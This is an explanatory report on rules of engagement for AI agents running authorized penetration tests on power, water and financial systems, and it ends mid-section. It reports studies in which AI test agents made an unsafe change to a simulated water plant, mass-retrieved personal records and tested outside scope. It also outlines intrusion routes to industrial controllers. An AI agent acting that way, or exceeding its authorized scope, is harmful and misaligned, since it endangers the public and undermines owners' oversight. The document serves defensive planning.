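# Rules of engagement for AI agents running authorized penetration tests on live infrastructure

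## What is an authorized penetration test?

A penetration test is an attack on a computer system that the system's owner has agreed to. The testers try to find weaknesses, and prove they are real, before a hostile attacker does. They use the methods of real intruders, such as guessing passwords, exploiting software faults and moving from one machine to the next. In most countries these acts would be crimes without the owner's permission. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) runs a scheme for testing public-sector systems and critical infrastructure. Its page on the scheme, *CHECK penetration testing*, compares a test to a visit to the doctor that finds high blood pressure while it is still treatable.

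Until recently, people did nearly all of this work, using automated tools. AI agents, which are language models that plan and act through software tools over many steps, can now do much of it. Owners of power, water and financial systems therefore have to decide whether, and within what limits, an agent may attack a live system, meaning one that is currently serving people. Those limits belong in the rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may touch, what they may do, when they must stop and whom they must call.

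### Scans, penetration tests and red team exercises

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) is the reference description of security testing for US federal agencies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it as Special Publication 800-115. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for the federal government, still lists it among the references for its *Highly Adaptive Cybersecurity Services (HACS)*.

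A vulnerability scan is an automated search in which software connects to each machine, identifies the programs it runs and compares them with a database of known flaws. It produces a list of possible weaknesses, many of them false alarms. In a penetration test, the tester also tries to use the flaws. If a scan shows that a server runs an outdated program, the tester tries to break in through it, looks for a saved password on the server and tries that password elsewhere. Most tests look for such combinations because several weaknesses together can give an intruder more access than any one alone. Scarfone and colleagues rate the risk to the target as minimal for reviewing documents and settings, moderate for scanning and high for penetration testing, which runs real attacks against working systems and can break them.

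A red team exercise is a longer authorized attack that imitates a particular adversary and also tests whether the defenders notice. It resembles what Scarfone and colleagues call covert testing, in which senior management has given permission but the IT staff do not know. Some organizations appoint a trusted intermediary, so that staff who detect the attack can find out whether it is real before they respond. In many exercises the intermediary is a control team, the few people inside the organization who know of the test and can halt it. Attackers in a covert test have to move slowly to stay hidden, and they take the easiest way in instead of cataloguing every weakness. The risk is also higher than in an open test, where IT staff can help limit the damage.

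### The stages of a test

Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into four phases. During planning, the two sides set goals, agree on rules and get management's approval, and nobody interacts with the target. Next, during discovery, the testers collect machine names, network addresses and employees' names, partly from public sources, and scan for the services each machine offers. They then compare those services with lists of known vulnerabilities.

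In the attack phase, the testers try to exploit the weaknesses they have found. A first success often gives only limited access, such as an ordinary user's account on one computer. The testers then try to gain administrator privileges, install more tools and look for other machines they can now reach. This returns them to the discovery phase, and the cycle can repeat many times. Reporting continues throughout the test. The testers keep logs, send the owner regular updates and finish with a report that rates each weakness and recommends a fix.

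The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) divides the same work into seven stages: pre-engagement interactions, intelligence gathering, threat modeling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation and reporting. Practitioners from banks, service providers and security vendors began it in 2009 to give buyers and sellers of tests a common language, according to its *FAQ*.

Nobody knows at the planning stage which machines a penetration test will reach, because each attack can lead to discoveries that make further attacks possible. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with capture-the-flag contests, the hacking competitions that researchers often use to measure AI systems. A contest has a stated objective and a clear sign of success, usually finding a hidden piece of text. In a real test, the permitted targets may be only part of a larger connected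 network, and each new password or service opens routes that the planners did not foresee, so the tester must repeatedly judge whether the next step is allowed.

### What the rules of engagement contain

NIST (2008) defines rules of engagement as "detailed guidelines and constraints established before the start of a security test". The rules also give testers permission to break into an organization's computers, which its policies normally forbid. PTES's *Pre-engagement Interactions* treats the scope (what the testers will test) and the rules of engagement (how they will test it) as separate matters, while the template in NIST's SP 800-115 includes the scope in the rules of engagement document.

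The scope lists the permitted targets, usually by IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network. An exclude list identifies machines the testers must leave alone; Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database too important to risk. Before the attack starts, the testers should check that the client owns the listed addresses. PTES warns of breaking into a machine and learning afterwards that it belongs to a hospital or a government agency. If another company hosts a system, that company must also consent.

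The template also calls for a list of allowed and forbidden activities, including whether testers may create, change or run files on the target and how they must handle those files afterwards. PTES treats denial of service, an attack that overloads a system until it stops responding, as a special case. It recommends that a client who needs to know how its service would cope have the attack run on an identical environment outside production.

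The rules also set the hours of testing, often evenings for a site in operation, and list the addresses the testers will connect from, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. PTES asks for a contact list that includes every tester, two technical contacts at the target and a senior manager at the client, with two round-the-clock ways to reach each person. Under the British scheme, described in NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer’s Guide*, one team leader is accountable for each test and must be reachable throughout.

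Testers may come across medical records or customers' bank details. PTES advises them to prove access without taking the data, for instance with a screenshot of a database's structure. The findings also need protection, because an intruder could use a list of working attacks. Testers should encrypt the findings and wipe their machines when the test ends.

The template requires criteria for halting the test, a plan for handling harm to the network or the discovery of a real attacker, and a procedure for restarting. Scarfone and colleagues recommend stopping until the organization has dealt with the incident and approved a restart, although in many cases only work on the affected systems needs to stop. They leave each organization to set its own criteria for halting, which would be very different for a water company and a bank.

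Finally, the leader of the test team and the organization's senior management sign the rules. Any later departure from them needs new permission, normally in writing, from whoever signed or is in command. PTES adds a "permission to test" document, in which the client accepts that testing can make systems unstable and agrees not to hold the testers liable for crashes. The client also takes on duties. For example, under Microsoft's *Rules of Engagement* for application testing, the team that requested the test may not change the running application until the test ends.

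### One company's rules

Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* is an example of these headings filled in by a security company. The permitted techniques include password spraying, in which an attacker tries a common password on many accounts. Praetorian limits its testers to "one attempt per account per hour". Many systems lock an account after a few wrong guesses in quick succession, so a faster attack could lock a whole workforce out of its computers.

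A second list contains actions that the testers must ask the client's permission to take, including creating accounts, changing passwords, removing security software and exploiting flaws that could corrupt a machine's memory. Most of these are state-changing actions, meaning they alter the target. The testers must explain the risk in their request, an authorized person must approve it, and the client should answer within two business days. Brute-force password attacks, denial of service and untested tools are forbidden outright.

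The scope clause is more surprising: "By default, all assets are in scope." The client must upload a list of exceptions. This suits a continuous test of an office network, where computers are often added and removed and a fixed list of targets would soon be out of date. But it also lets the tester attack any machine the client forgot to exclude. That default would be hard to justify on a network that controls physical equipment, where old and poorly documented devices are common.

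### What changes when the tester is an AI agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that gives it tools and runs its commands. The harness sends the model a description of the task, and the model generates a command, such as one to scan an address. The harness runs the command and returns the result, which the model uses to write the next command. An agent may repeat this loop hundreds of times without a person typing anything. Yu and colleagues, for example, used Claude Code, a harness from the American company Anthropic, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

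A limit in the rules of engagement can be written into the model's instructions or enforced by the harness. The model will usually follow its instructions, but a check in the harness can block a forbidden command whatever the model writes, as long as the agent can't bypass the check.

Rules written for people depend on qualities that an agent does not automatically have, above all professional judgment. Scarfone and colleagues expect the testers and the client's contact to meet and discuss any question about scope, but a tester has to notice the question first. Praetorian forbids "high-risk process activities" without the client's collaboration and leaves the tester to recognize them. NCC Group, a security company that sells human testing and so has an interest in the answer, argues in *Why AI will not fully replace humans for web penetration testing* that people supply this judgment, while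 automated tools can disrupt applications by sending too much traffic. Human judgment also has limits. In the experiment by Yu and colleagues, testing outside the scope was more common when people had an AI assistant.

A second hidden assumption is that the tester works at human speed. A rule with no rate limit relies on the fact that a person can type only so many commands in an hour. Praetorian's password clause works well for an agent because it contains a number, but its allowance for "low-volume" scanning still needs a limit on connections per second. The ban on untested tools raises a related problem because agents often write small programs during a task and run them immediately.

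PTES also warns human testers that it is "the tester who ultimately will have to answer for any transgressions". An agent cannot lose a career or go to prison, so people and companies have to be responsible for what it does. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, therefore advises buyers to make sure that contracts and insurance explicitly cover the AI's autonomous actions, and to enforce the agent's limits with technical controls. The NIST template asks for the names of all personnel, with background checks where needed, and for a list of tools. An agent doesn't clearly fit under either heading, because it chooses its own actions, as personnel do, but nobody can vet or phone it like a member of staff.

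The OWASP Foundation, a nonprofit that works on software security, has begun to fill this gap with its Autonomous Penetration Testing Standard. The first version appeared in April 2026, according to *OWASP APTS*, a guide from the testing company Astra. OWASP presents the standard as a complement to PTES. It lists 173 requirements, including 26 on enforcing scope and 19 on human oversight. A basic platform has to meet 72 of them, while the full set is for critical infrastructure and the most autonomous systems. No body certifies compliance, and vendors may assess themselves, so a buyer still has to ask who did the assessment.

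### Operational technology and an example utility

Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes the control loop at the center of OT. A sensor measures something, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the measurement with a target value, the set point, and sends a command to a pump, valve or breaker. The controller is often a small industrial computer called a programmable logic controller (PLC). Operators watch the process and adjust set points from screens in a control room.

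NIST advises organizations to separate their office and control networks with a buffer network, often called a demilitarized zone (DMZ), so that no traffic passes directly between them. A fictional water utility that serves a town of 20,000 people follows this advice.

| Network | What is on it | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Office | Email, billing and staff computers | 10.1.0.0 to 10.1.255.255 |
| Buffer | A server with copies of plant readings; a remote access server for engineers | 10.2.0.0 to 10.2.0.255 |
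| Control | Operator screens; an engineering workstation; PLC 1 and PLC 2 | 10.3.0.0 to 10.3.0.255 |

PLC 1 starts the pumps when the water in the town's tower falls below three meters and stops them at five. PLC 2 reads a sensor in the outgoing water and adjusts a small dosing pump to hold the chlorine concentration at one milligram per liter. Engineers can load new programs into both PLCs from the workstation. An outside company hosts the website where customers pay their bills.

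An intruder might start with a deceptive email to a billing clerk, find an engineer's password on the office network and use it to log in to the remote access server. From there, the intruder could reach the engineering workstation and then the PLCs. A penetration tester, whether a person or an agent, could follow the same route and then either read the chlorine set point, which would show that an intruder could get that far, or write a new value, which would change the town's drinking water. The rules of engagement should settle that choice before the test begins.

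## Why can a test damage a live system?

Writing a new value to a chlorine controller is dangerous, but testers have also stopped production by sending messages meant only to identify the machines on a network. The rules of engagement for a live control system therefore have to cover the search for targets as well as the attack.

### The accidents behind the warnings

*Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems* (Duggan, 2005), a report from Sandia National Laboratories, describes three accidents. Two began with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address in a range to find out which machines answer. On a network that controlled nine-foot robotic arms, an arm whose controller had been on standby swung around 180 degrees. The person in the room happened to be out of reach. At a chip factory, a sweep meant to produce an inventory hung the system that controlled production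 and ruined $50,000 worth of wafers. In the third accident, a gas utility had hired a security company to test its office network. The testers strayed into a part of the network connected directly to the control system, which locked up, and the utility could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours.

*Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023; NIST SP 800-82) retells all three accidents without dates. *Safe Active Scanning for Energy Delivery Systems* (Helms, Salazar and colleagues, 2017) examines why scanning has such a bad reputation among control system operators. Most papers that reported problems cited Duggan, and an incident database dated two of the accidents to 1998 and one to 2004. The best-known evidence is therefore more than twenty years old, and Duggan does not say what went wrong inside the devices. Later experiments and accidents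 fill much of that gap.

### Controllers that hang

Every device on a network needs software that receives and interprets messages. On an industrial controller, this software may have handled only the few kinds of message that the plant uses. Duggan explains that sloppy programming can then go unnoticed until a scanner sends a much wider range of messages. A message that the programmer did not foresee can crash the program or the whole device. Old software is also common, because OT equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer.

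Helms and colleagues scanned 38 devices in test facilities at three US national laboratories. One device stopped communicating until someone switched it off and on again. It was a protective relay, which detects electrical faults and opens a breaker to isolate them. The researchers traced the failure to scans of two ports, the numbered channels through which a device receives messages. Repeated scans of one port locked up the relay in one trial, but 71 scans had no effect in a repeat trial. The researchers could reproduce the failure reliably only by scanning the two ports one after the other. An owner who rehearses a scan once on a replica and sees no problem could still crash the live device.

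*A Taxonomy for Contrasting Industrial Control Systems Asset Discovery Tools* (2022) reports two more failures, from a laboratory network of six industrial devices. Nmap, the most widely used free scanner, was running with standard options when it made a PLC flash its lights and stop working until the researchers cut the power. The manufacturer could not reproduce the fault and said the product had reached the end of its life, although many plants still use it. A scanning technique shared by several other tools also disabled a device until someone restarted it by hand.

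### Control loops that miss deadlines

A controller can also keep running but respond too late. Many times a second, a PLC reads its sensors, runs its program, handles network messages and then sets its outputs. If it has to handle a flood of messages, it sets its outputs late. A valve that fills containers on a conveyor belt, for example, would close late and overfill them.

In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Niedermaier, Malchow and colleagues (2018) measured how heavy network traffic affects 16 controllers from six manufacturers. They wired instruments to the controllers' outputs and sent traffic for ten minutes at a time. One controller stopped, another took more than 1,000 times as long per cycle, and a third showed no measurable change. Even the timing of a Siemens model with a robustness certificate became less regular. The certificate allows an error of 40 milliseconds (4%) on a signal that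 repeats once a second, although this controller normally completes a cycle in less than one millisecond.

These were deliberate floods, much heavier than a careful scan. *Analysis of Industrial Device Architectures for Real-Time Operations under Denial of Service* (2020) also tested an ordinary Nmap scan. On single-core devices, some cycles ran late, though the average stayed the same. On dual-core devices, the scan caused no extra delays, and a design that ran the control program on a separate processor showed no measurable change under any attack. The effect of a scan or flood therefore depends heavily on the controller's hardware, which a tester cannot identify from its network address alone.

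The problem affects equipment that utilities use. WaterISAC's *PLC Cycle Time Influences (Update A) (ICSA-19-106-03)* (2019) passed on a US government warning about PLCs from ABB, Phoenix Contact, Schneider Electric, Siemens and WAGO, including products used in the water and energy sectors. In 2006, with no tester involved, the operators of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had to shut down a reactor after PLCs stopped responding and two water pumps failed. Stouffer and colleagues report that the devices later crashed in tests when they received too much traffic. The plant had installed redundant PLCs, but on the same network.

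### Commands without a sender

Engineers designed many industrial protocols, the languages controllers use to exchange messages, for networks with no outside connection. Helms and colleagues explain that these engineers saw no need for authentication, which checks who sent a message. In Modbus, one of the most common of these protocols, a message that changes a setting contains a device number, a function code, the address of a memory cell (called a register) and the new value. It has no password or field for the sender's identity, so any machine that can reach the PLC can send a valid command.

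Read and write commands also look very similar. In Modbus, function code 3 reads registers and function code 6 writes to one. An agent that tries every function code to learn which ones a PLC supports would send write commands along with the harmless ones.

Attackers have exploited this openness. In 2000 a rejected job applicant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio transmitter to break into the controls of a sewage system as many as 46 times and released about a million liters of raw sewage. US agencies warned in August 2026 that intruders were attacking Siemens PLCs. According to Tenable's *Frequently asked questions about the active threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, no single patch can stop the attacks because they do not depend on a single flaw. Some newer equipment is better protected. 1898 & Co., a consultancy that works with infrastructure operators, notes that recent Siemens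 firmware secures its messages with keys specific to each session.

Ho's *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing* reports a small pilot at Stanford University in which four AI agents each attacked a simulated water treatment plant for thirty minutes. An automatic check tested every 20 seconds whether the plant was working and its chemicals were at safe levels. Three agents passed every check. The fourth passed only 17% and made one unsafe change to the plant, but it found eight of the ten known weaknesses, while the others found one or two. The pilot ran each model only once, so it doesn't establish how often agents cause such damage.

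### Safety trips and slow restarts

Dangerous processes often have a separate safety system that shuts them down when a measurement leaves the safe range. It may also do so when data is missing. At the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia in 2008, an engineer's software update restarted one Windows computer and reset data on the control system. The safety system treated the missing data as a fall in cooling water and shut down the reactor for 48 hours. A tester who stops a sensor or controller from sending data could cause the same kind of shutdown without touching the safety system.

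Testing the safety system is even riskier. In 2017 attackers loaded malware onto safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. The controllers had three processors that compared their code, found a mismatch and shut the plant down. This protected the workers, but an unplanned shutdown of a power station or waterworks can leave customers without service.

Stouffer and colleagues warn that restarting a crashed computer, the usual remedy in an office, may be unacceptable in OT, where owners often plan outages days or weeks ahead. A hung device may also be at an unstaffed site, hours from the nearest engineer. Restarting can even cause an accident. At NASA, a security patch and the reboot that followed stopped an engineering oven from running properly, and the resulting fire destroyed spacecraft hardware. The reboot had also disabled an alarm, so nobody noticed the fire for three and a half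 hours.

Physical damage can happen before anyone has time to respond. *RISK* (2026) describes an auditing method that looks for attacks from which a plant cannot recover in time, even after it detects them. On test systems for manufacturing, chemical processing and water treatment, the method identified such scenarios at rates of 73%, 77% and 78%. These attacks were generated on purpose, so the figures don't measure how likely a random mistake is to be irreversible. They suggest, however, that quick detection alone is weak protection.

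### How fragile are modern devices?

Helms and colleagues concluded from their one failure in 38 that scanning was unlikely to harm energy systems. Two energy companies told them they scanned routinely with only minor problems. A device's age was a poor guide to whether it would fail. The relay that failed was modern, while three older devices, with designs dating from as early as the 1980s, passed.

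That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. A sample of 38 is compatible with a true failure rate from less than 1% to about 14%, and even if the risk per device is small, the chance that at least one fails grows with the size of the network. For the older devices, the researchers mainly checked whether each one still answered messages and had a working front panel, so they would have missed the late control cycles that Niedermaier and colleagues measured. At one laboratory, the devices and the network were also far less busy than they might be in a working plant. Most modern devices probably survive an ordinary scan, but an owner cannot assume that a particular one will.

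Practice remains divided over active scanning of industrial equipment. Tenable's *ICS/SCADA Smart Scanning* describes a mode of the company's scanner that runs 90% fewer checks and stops as soon as it recognizes an industrial device. 1898 & Co. forbids all active contact with Siemens controllers, including port scans, in its plan for finding intruders. *Latency-Neutral Passive Cyber Monitoring for Grid-Edge Operational Technology Networks* (2026) favors only listening to network traffic, because frequent requests can overwhelm the low-powered processors in older grid equipment.

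Avoiding all contact also has a drawback, because listening alone can't reveal a silent device, such as a forgotten modem or an intruder's dormant machine. According to *AI Revolution in OT Cybersecurity*, a blog post by the industry alliance ISAGCA, many owners skip penetration tests because of the danger and rely on risk assessments instead.

### Power, water and finance

On a power grid, generation has to match consumption from second to second. If it doesn't, the frequency of the current drifts, and automatic equipment disconnects generators or customers. Faults can also spread. Suppose two lines with a capacity of 100 megawatts each carry 60 megawatts to a city. If a breaker opens on one line, all 120 megawatts flow through the other, and its protective relay disconnects it too. This can happen before anyone has read the first alarm. In Ukraine in 2015, attackers remotely operated breakers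 at more than 50 substations and cut off over 225,000 customers. They also corrupted the firmware (built-in software) of communication devices at the substations, damage that a restart would not repair.

Water systems have storage, which gives operators time to respond to a failure. The example utility's 20,000 customers might use 167 cubic meters an hour, and each meter of depth in the tower might hold 250 cubic meters. If PLC 1 failed just as the level reached three meters, the town would have about four and a half hours of water left, enough time for an engineer to drive to the plant and start the pumps by hand. Storage helps much less with a dosing error, because contaminated water may already be in the tower or the pipes when somebody notices. A test at a waterworks therefore requires monitoring water quality as well as pumps and pressure.

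Financial systems mostly run on ordinary computers, which tolerate scans and restarts better than OT equipment does. Stouffer and colleagues list the confidentiality and integrity of data as the main concerns for such systems, and human safety as the main concern in OT. At worst, a bank test could leave records wrong, halt payments and cause customers to lose confidence and withdraw their money. A tester who transfers one dollar to prove access changes at least two accounts, and other systems may use the new balances before anyone reverses the transfer. Restoring last night's backup would erase the test transfer along with every genuine payment made since.

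A test can harm data without interrupting the service. Ho also had the four agents attack an imitation business website with customer records. One agent never interrupted the service, yet it retrieved personal records 21,619 times, counting repeats. A monitor that checked only whether the site was up would have detected no problem.

### Test actions ranked by hazard

Duggan lists safer ways to get most of the information that a scan provides. To find machines, testers can read the address tables in network equipment, follow the cables or listen to traffic. They can log in to a computer and list its open ports from the inside, or scan a duplicate. They can also compare software versions with public lists of known flaws instead of probing for them. Together with the later experiments, his list supports this rough order, from least to most hazardous:

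| Rank | Test action | What the live system receives | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read settings files; listen to a copy of the traffic | Nothing | Mistakes when installing the listening equipment |
| 2 | Log in to a computer and list its open ports | One ordinary login | Extra load on an old machine |
| 3 | Ask a known device for its model number in its own protocol | A few valid messages | A hang, if its software is poor |
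| 4 | Ping sweep | A short message to every address | A hang or movement in a device nobody had listed |
| 5 | Port scan | Up to thousands of messages per device | Late control cycles; hangs |
| 6 | Identify services and scan for vulnerabilities | Unusual or invalid messages | Crashes |
| 7 | Exploit a flaw | Input that makes a program misbehave | Crashes, loss of control |
| 8 | Write values, load programs or restart devices | Valid commands | A direct physical effect |

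The order is approximate, because speed and the type of device also matter. A slow port scan of a new controller may be safer than a ping sweep that reaches an old one. Even a failed attack could disrupt an industrial system, as Sabin (2026) notes in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*.

Only rank 8 consists entirely of actions meant to change a system's state. A rule that forbids only such actions would have permitted both ping sweeps Duggan describes.

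### From a scan to the drinking water

Suppose the example utility adopts such a rule, so an agent may look for machines on the control network but must not write to them. At 2:05 p.m., the agent starts a scan from the remote access server to identify the services on every address in that network.

The main pumps are delivering 400 cubic meters of water an hour. PLC 2 is running its dosing pump at 400 grams of chlorine an hour to keep the concentration at one milligram per liter. The scanner sends PLC 2 a message that the controller's software cannot interpret, and the control program stops. PLC 2 holds its last output, as many controllers do when they fail, so the dosing pump keeps running at the same rate. The operator's screen still shows the last reading, which was normal. The agent records a few open ports and moves on to the next address.

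At 3:00 the water in the tower reaches five meters, and PLC 1 correctly stops the main pumps. The dosing pump still adds 400 grams of chlorine an hour to the still water in the pipe, because PLC 2, which should detect the rising concentration and stop the dosing, is not working. By 6:00 the town has used 500 cubic meters of water, the tower is down to three meters, and PLC 1 restarts the main pumps. They push 1.2 kilograms of accumulated chlorine toward the town. Mixed into the first 100 cubic meters, it adds 12 milligrams to every liter, twelve times the set point.

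A switch that cuts power to the dosing pump when the flow stops would prevent this, as would a chlorine alarm that does not depend on PLC 2. Setting PLC 2 to turn its outputs off when it fails would only change the harm, because the utility would then send out water without chlorine. The agent has obeyed its rule and never written a value. Its log shows a successful scan that ended hours before the first customer complained about the water.

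## How do power, water and finance test themselves now?

Large banks in Britain and the European Union already hire testers to attack the systems that run their daily business. North American power companies mostly rehearse their response to an attack without touching the grid. No US federal law requires a water utility to run a penetration test. An owner who wants an AI agent to test a live system will therefore find detailed rules to build on in finance, a few in power and almost none in water.

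### GridEx and the simulated grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards for the high-voltage grid, has held a security exercise called GridEx every two years since 2011. NERC's Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which passes threat warnings between utilities, organizes it. GridEx VIII took place on November 18 and 19, 2025. According to the American Public Power Association, more than 370 organizations took part, and participation was 48% higher than in 2023.

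The planners write a scenario and break it into injects, which are messages describing simulated events to participants. Control room staff might first learn that a breaker has opened at a substation, and then that their screens have frozen. After each inject, they decide what they would do and whom they would call. PJM (2025), which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., asked its member companies to prepare one to three injects each. They could take part on a training simulator, where software calculates how the grid would respond, or in a tabletop exercise, where people only talk through their decisions. A wrong decision cannot cut off a customer's power in either format.

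SANS, a security training company, described the GridEx VIII scenario on its registration page as a coordinated attack by a hostile state. Utility Dive reports that in one part of the scenario, drones attacked a transformer station and the switchyard of a nuclear plant. The scenario also included a sporting event and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026). Executives held a separate tabletop exercise on November 20.

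NERC released its lessons from the exercise on March 2, 2026. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* reproduces three of the recommendations. NERC recommended that military bases and the power industry work out together how much reliable electricity the bases need. It also recommended that the regional coordinators who oversee the grid and the council of utility executives that deals with the government improve their communications for a large emergency, and that the US and Canadian governments identify technology that utilities may legally use against drones.

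All three concern cooperation between organizations. The exercise can reveal that two control rooms would struggle to reach each other, but it cannot find an old password on a utility's server, because nobody attacks the server. GridEx therefore offers little guidance on how to limit an AI tester, though its injects could help a utility prepare for one. For example, a utility could send the message "the agent has just restarted a relay" during an exercise and find out whether the person who receives it knows how to stop the test.

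### Attacking real equipment on an island

In the US Department of Energy's Liberty Eclipse exercise, a red team attacks real grid equipment isolated from the public grid. The department held it with the military research agency DARPA on Plum Island, New York, in November 2018. Engineers had to restart a dead grid from its own generators while the red team attacked the control systems. Later editions have given utilities' operators and security staff similar practice.

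On isolated equipment, testers can take the most hazardous actions, such as opening breakers and loading new programs into controllers. If a relay locks up, engineers can walk over and restart it, and only the island's test loads lose power. Such a site is therefore a good place to learn how an agent behaves when it controls physical equipment. But the site is not a copy of any particular utility. It won't contain the forgotten modem in one company's substation or the outdated firmware in another's, so good results there do not establish that an agent would be safe on either network.

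### What CIP-010 allows on a working grid

NERC's standard CIP-010-4, which took effect in 2022, contains the main testing duty for power companies. It requires vulnerability assessments, which look for weaknesses but need not exploit them. Owners of high-impact and medium-impact systems must do one at least every 15 months, and it may be a paper review of settings and documents. Owners of high-impact systems, which are those at the control centers of large grid operators, must also do an active assessment at least every 36 months, where technically feasible. In an active assessment, software contacts the machines. NERC's guidance describes scans to find machines, open ports and known flaws.

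An owner can run the active assessment either in a test environment that replicates the live system's basic configuration or on the live system itself, "in a manner that minimizes adverse effects". An owner who uses a test environment must document how it differs from the live system and how the assessment accounted for those differences. CIP-010 also requires an active assessment of most new equipment before the owner connects it to the live system.

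Suppose a control center has 40 servers and its replica has 12. The owner scans the replica, finds that one program crashes when it receives an unexpected message, and fixes it. The owner would have to record in the report that the replica carried no live traffic and lacked, for example, an old server that exchanges data with a neighboring utility. These differences show which machines could still respond to a scan in unknown ways.

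The live option leaves far more to the owner's judgment. CIP-010 does not limit connections per second, require anyone to watch the equipment during the scan or list conditions for stopping. An owner of the relay that failed in the study by Helms and colleagues could have scanned each port separately, seen no problem and believed in good faith that the method minimized adverse effects. The standard also does not distinguish between scans run by a person and scans run by an AI agent. An owner could probably use an agent for the assessment today but would remain responsible for the result.

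This requirement also does not apply to low-impact systems, and NERC's standards mostly leave out local distribution networks, the kind that attackers switched off in Ukraine in 2015.

### How banks attack their own live systems

In 2014, the Bank of England launched CBEST, a scheme for red team exercises at important financial firms. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU then made such exercises compulsory for its most important financial institutions through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. DORA's term for these exercises is threat-led penetration testing, because the testers imitate the attackers most likely to target the institution. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190 sets out the details, and the European Central Bank revised TIBER-EU in 2025 to match.

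Article 26 of DORA requires testers to work on "live production systems" that support critical or important functions, rather than on a replica. The test is meant to show whether the institution's defenses and staff would stop an intruder, and a replica has no staff watching it.

A fictional bank that handles instant payments shows how a test under TIBER-EU proceeds.

**Preparation.** The authority in charge of testing notifies the bank, which appoints a control team. The team proposes which functions to test and sets flags, which are goals the testers must reach to prove their access. One flag might be to create a one-euro payment in the payment system without releasing it. The authority must approve the scope.

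**Threat intelligence.** An outside company studies which attackers might target the bank, how they operate and what they could learn about the bank from public sources. It proposes scenarios, and the control team's leader selects at least three. In one of them, a criminal group enters through a supplier and tries to send fraudulent payments.

In the red team test, the testers turn the scenarios into a plan. Once the authority approves it, they attack for at least 12 weeks and report progress at least once a week. If the bank's defenders block every deceptive email for a month, the control team can give the testers a leg-up, such as an employee's laptop and password, so they can spend the remaining weeks on the payment system.

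In the closure phase, the bank tells its defenders about the test. The testers deliver a report within four weeks of the end of the attack, and within ten weeks both sides go through the attack together, step by step. They also hold a purple team exercise, in which attackers and defenders work openly to try other steps the attackers might have taken. The bank then sends the authority a plan for fixing the weaknesses.

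CBEST has much the same structure, with stages called initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure. It leaves more to supervisors and to the agreement for each test.

| | DORA and TIBER-EU | CBEST |
|---|---|---|
| How often | At least every three years; the authority can change the interval | When supervisors ask, with no interval fixed in law |
| Length of the attack | At least 12 weeks | Agreed for each test |
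| Outside testers | A manager with five years' experience and two more testers with two years each; at least five references; insurance against misconduct and negligence | A company accredited for CBEST, with staff who hold certificates from CREST, an accreditation body for security testers |
| Who can halt the test | The leader of the control team | The firm's control group |

DORA lets some institutions use their own employees as testers, but they must hire outside testers for every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outside testers.

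### The control team

The control team makes it possible to attack a live system in secret, and it stays small to keep the secret. A defender who believes the attack is real might call the police or disconnect the payment system, so the team needs people senior enough to intervene and familiar enough with the systems to judge how much harm a failure would do.

Before the attack, the control team has to assess the risks, including interrupted services, corrupted data and systems that are not properly restored afterwards. TIBER-EU's first version, in 2018, already prohibited destroying equipment, making uncontrolled changes to data or programs, and endangering the continuity of critical services. It also prohibited blackmail, threats and bribes, though real criminals might use them.

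During the attack, the control team's leader can suspend the test if it threatens data, equipment or services at the bank, its suppliers or the wider financial sector. If the defenders discover the test, the control team must propose a way to continue in secret and get the authority's approval. As a last resort, also with approval, the test can continue as a purple team exercise, which still counts toward the 12 weeks.

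These powers rely on the testers' cooperation. The control team usually learns what the testers are doing from their reports and phone calls, and a suspension takes effect when the testers read the message and stop. Weekly reports may be enough for a team that sends a few careful commands a day, but an agent that runs one command every five seconds would run about 120,000 between reports.

### No place for an AI tester in the financial rules

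DORA, its 2025 delegated regulation, TIBER-EU and CBEST contain no rules for AI testers. Their requirements are written for human testers with years of experience, references from earlier clients and exam certificates. A new version of a language model has no references, and a good record for the previous version may not apply to it.

A qualified team could still use an agent as a tool, as it would use a scanner. The manager would remain in charge, and the insurance would have to cover the agent's actions. Replacing the two junior testers with agents would be harder to reconcile with the regulation, which requires a minimum number of experienced staff. In exceptional circumstances, an institution may hire testers who don't meet all the criteria if it takes steps to offset the risk. This exception helps when qualified companies are scarce, but to use it for an agent, a bank would have to persuade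 its authority that software can count as a tester.

The experience requirement is a rough proxy for whether a tester will recognize a dangerous step, which the rules cannot measure directly. Five years of work without a serious accident is reasonable evidence that a person will. An owner could ask for better evidence about an agent, such as the results of several hundred trial runs on a replica, because an agent, unlike a person, can repeat the same test many times.

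### Water: an assessment every five years

Under America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018, a drinking water system that serves more than 3,300 people must assess its risks every five years, including risks to its computers and control systems. It must certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that it has done so and then prepare an emergency plan. The example utility, with 20,000 customers, had to certify its latest assessment by June 30, 2026. An employee with a checklist can meet this requirement without sending any messages to PLC 1 or PLC 2.

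The EPA tried in 2023 to add cybersecurity to the regular inspections of water systems, but it withdrew the rule after several Republican-led states challenged it in court, according to CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector*. Many utilities would have trouble paying for a serious test anyway. Sabin (2026) notes in *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* that they often lack the money and security staff that larger operators have.

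### Project Watershed 250

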